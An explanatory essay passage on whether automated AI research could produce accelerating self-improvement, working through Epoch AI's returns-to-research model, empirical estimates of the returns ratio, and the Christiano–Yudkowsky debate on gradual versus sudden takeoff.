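Economists have a simple model for this comparison. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, such as the hours of research it produces on a given set of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of *A* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps at any one time. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, so its role is similar to that of a rising *R*.

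Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and the formula gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which Epoch AI calls the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The length of each doubling compared with the last is 2^(β − λ). The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

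| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times the last | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Same as the last | 10 years |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.11 times the last | 16.7 years |

In the top row, the doublings keep getting shorter, so the formula gives infinite growth after about 15 years. Physical limits would prevent this in any real system. The first ten doublings are more informative. They multiply the software's efficiency by 1,024 in every row, but the accelerating case gets there only a little more than twice as fast as the slowing one.

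This is a problem for Yudkowsky's view that the process must either race ahead or get stuck. In the top row, the AI improves itself without outside help, yet after ten doublings, each doubling still takes about half as long as the first. Progress would be steady and accelerate gently. For a sudden jump, λ would have to exceed β by much more, or the first doubling would have to take days instead of a year.

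In the model, enough labour always produces the next improvement eventually, however difficult it is. But if that improvement requires an idea that none of the AIs can form, more labour won't help, and progress stops whatever the exponents are.

### What a programming lead changes

The model can represent a programming lead by giving the AI more research labour than its general ability would suggest. If the lead multiplies *L* by ten at every stage, which is generous because programming is only part of research, the growth rate rises by a factor of 10^λ but the exponent on *A* stays the same. Each doubling takes less time than it would without the lead, but the ratio of its length to that of the previous doubling doesn't change.

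A fixed lead makes growth start faster but doesn't determine whether it accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the tenfold lead cuts the first doubling from a year to three months, and each later doubling still takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.35, the first doubling takes a little over five months, but each later one still takes 1.11 times as long as the one before, so the ninth would again take about a year.

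The starting speed can matter a great deal. Even in the slowing case, those eight doublings make the software 256 times as efficient in a little over five years, compared with almost 12 years without the lead. An AI could transform the world during a temporary burst of progress.

A lead that grows as the software improves, by contrast, changes the exponent. If each doubling of *A* multiplies research labour by 2.7 instead of 2, growth no longer slows down even with λ = 0.35. A programming lead could turn slowing growth into accelerating growth only if it kept widening in this way. The evidence that it will is mixed so far, since AI has improved at mathematics and computer use about as fast as at programming.

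### Estimates of the ratio

Epoch AI got its best estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how much each accepted change improves the program's play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into savings in computing time. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the critical value of 1, but the error is too large to rule out a ratio above it.

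For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were all above 1. These estimates are much less reliable, because Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress for each field, in effect a single data point, and measured effort by counting people who had published papers. Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The model assumes that better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, but a vision system that needs less computing power to train doesn't necessarily need less to run.

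The ratio for the whole economy is far lower. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States and got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, which helps Yudkowsky's case. But if Stockfish is the best guide, those returns may still be too low for improvement to speed up.

Forethought thinks acceleration is somewhat more likely. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson has started from a ratio of about 1.4, which Epoch AI estimated for training vision systems. After adjusting it for the differences between that case and an automated laboratory, he reached a central guess of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

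That range includes everything from rapid slowing to rapid acceleration. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related paper by Davidson and Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that a formal model would make such numbers look more reliable than they are. Ho and Whitfill found similar uncertainty when they estimated the ratio for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that lay on both sides of 1.

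These estimates all describe how fast software improved when more people worked on it, not when AIs did the research. They also leave out the experiments that researchers need to run, which take computing power, so a shortage of it could keep growth from accelerating even if the ratio is above 1.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether one step of AI progress is currently enough to produce the next. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

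They broke the loop into three steps. First, a model that scores one point higher on the index raises research effort by some unknown percentage. Second, they assumed that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes software about 1 percent more efficient, because both had roughly tripled each year. Third, a 15 percent gain in efficiency adds about one point to the index. So if a one-point improvement raises research effort by 15 percent, it leads to another one-point improvement, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

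They then estimated how much each point had raised productivity so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from their newest model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Each point therefore produces a little more than half of the next one, so *k* in the domino analogy is about 0.56. Such an AI multiplies progress from other sources but can't keep accelerating by itself.

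The 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the value of a point had climbed steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. But the authors thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate, and staff productivity isn't the same as total research effort. If the true gain was twofold, the average would be about 4 percent, and the latest point would be worth less than 9 percent.

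The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on software becoming three times as efficient each year. If the true figure is tenfold, as Epoch AI has guessed, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

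Hanson's point about social growth fits this analysis too, because Cunningham and colleagues include a wider loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. Progress could therefore accelerate through the economy even if no AI can improve itself fast enough alone. That loop would be slower, because people have to build data centres and power stations.

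### Gradual or sudden?

If AI gets better at programming faster than at other skills, self-improvement begins before the AI reaches human level overall. This supports the case for gradual change that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre system will speed up research, so the excellent one will arrive in a world that is already changing quickly.

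The gradual change Christiano expected would still be fast. He expected the world's economic output to double within four years before it first doubled within one. At recent rates of growth, a doubling takes more than 20 years.

Events so far fit his argument better than the idea of a seed AI that reaches human level with a large surplus of skill. By the spring of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, while the best AI systems could solve almost none of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Whatever boost a programming lead gives to AI research had therefore begun years before anyone could agree that AI had reached human level. Reaching that level will already have used up part of the surplus that Yudkowsky expected the AI to have at that point.

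Yudkowsky's main answer is that a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps to raise *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission caused. While *k* was below 1, the number of neutrons rose after each step and then levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. A mediocre self-improving AI might similarly make modest gains for years, then pass the critical point after one more small improvement.

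The reactor also shows why passing that point needn't be sudden. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes only because about 0.6 percent of them appear after a delay. If they had all appeared immediately, the same *k* would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that edits its own source code and benefits at once. A language model can rewrite the program around it within hours, but a laboratory needs weeks or months to train a new model. Long training runs would make even a self-sustaining process look gradual for a while.

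Yudkowsky has also pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, yet only humans build rockets. He took this as a hint that general intelligence may become far more powerful once the last few pieces are in place, and he expected a jump when an AI first understands AI theory as researchers do. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so easy gains in that skill remained unused. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to overlook such gains.

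But a lead in programming could produce a jump. In the earlier ten-week project example, the total speed-up rose from 1.6 times to about eight times once the AI could also do the non-coding work faster than people. The larger the lead in programming, the more the AI can gain when its weakest research skill catches up. Developers would probably see that skill improving for some time before the jump, but they might not know how close it was to being good enough.

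The weaker skills may also never improve as fast as programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI to optimize its own software from the broad ones that most work requires. The self-improvement loop can run even if only the narrow abilities improve. An AI might accelerate at coding, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can check, while progressing slowly elsewhere. Its lead in programming would then keep growing, and it might reach human level in general long after its fastest period of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a narrow system might discover a learning method that helps with everything, which would quickly close the gap.

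The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, expects very short gaps between these stages. In the scenario, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, an AI researcher vastly better than any human in November, and a general superintelligence in December. To calculate the gaps, the group estimated how long each step would take people without AI's help, then divided that time by how much faster AI would make the research.

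The forecast therefore depends on how quickly that speed-up grows. If people alone would need about five years to get from the coder to the researcher, AI would have to make research 12 times as fast on average to get there in five months. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, it would take two and a half years.

Other forecasters have been more cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 8 percent. These forecasts predate the rapid gains in AI programming in 2026, so they may be too low. But a tripling would still be far less than the twelvefold speed-up that the step from coder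 to researcher requires in *AI 2027*.
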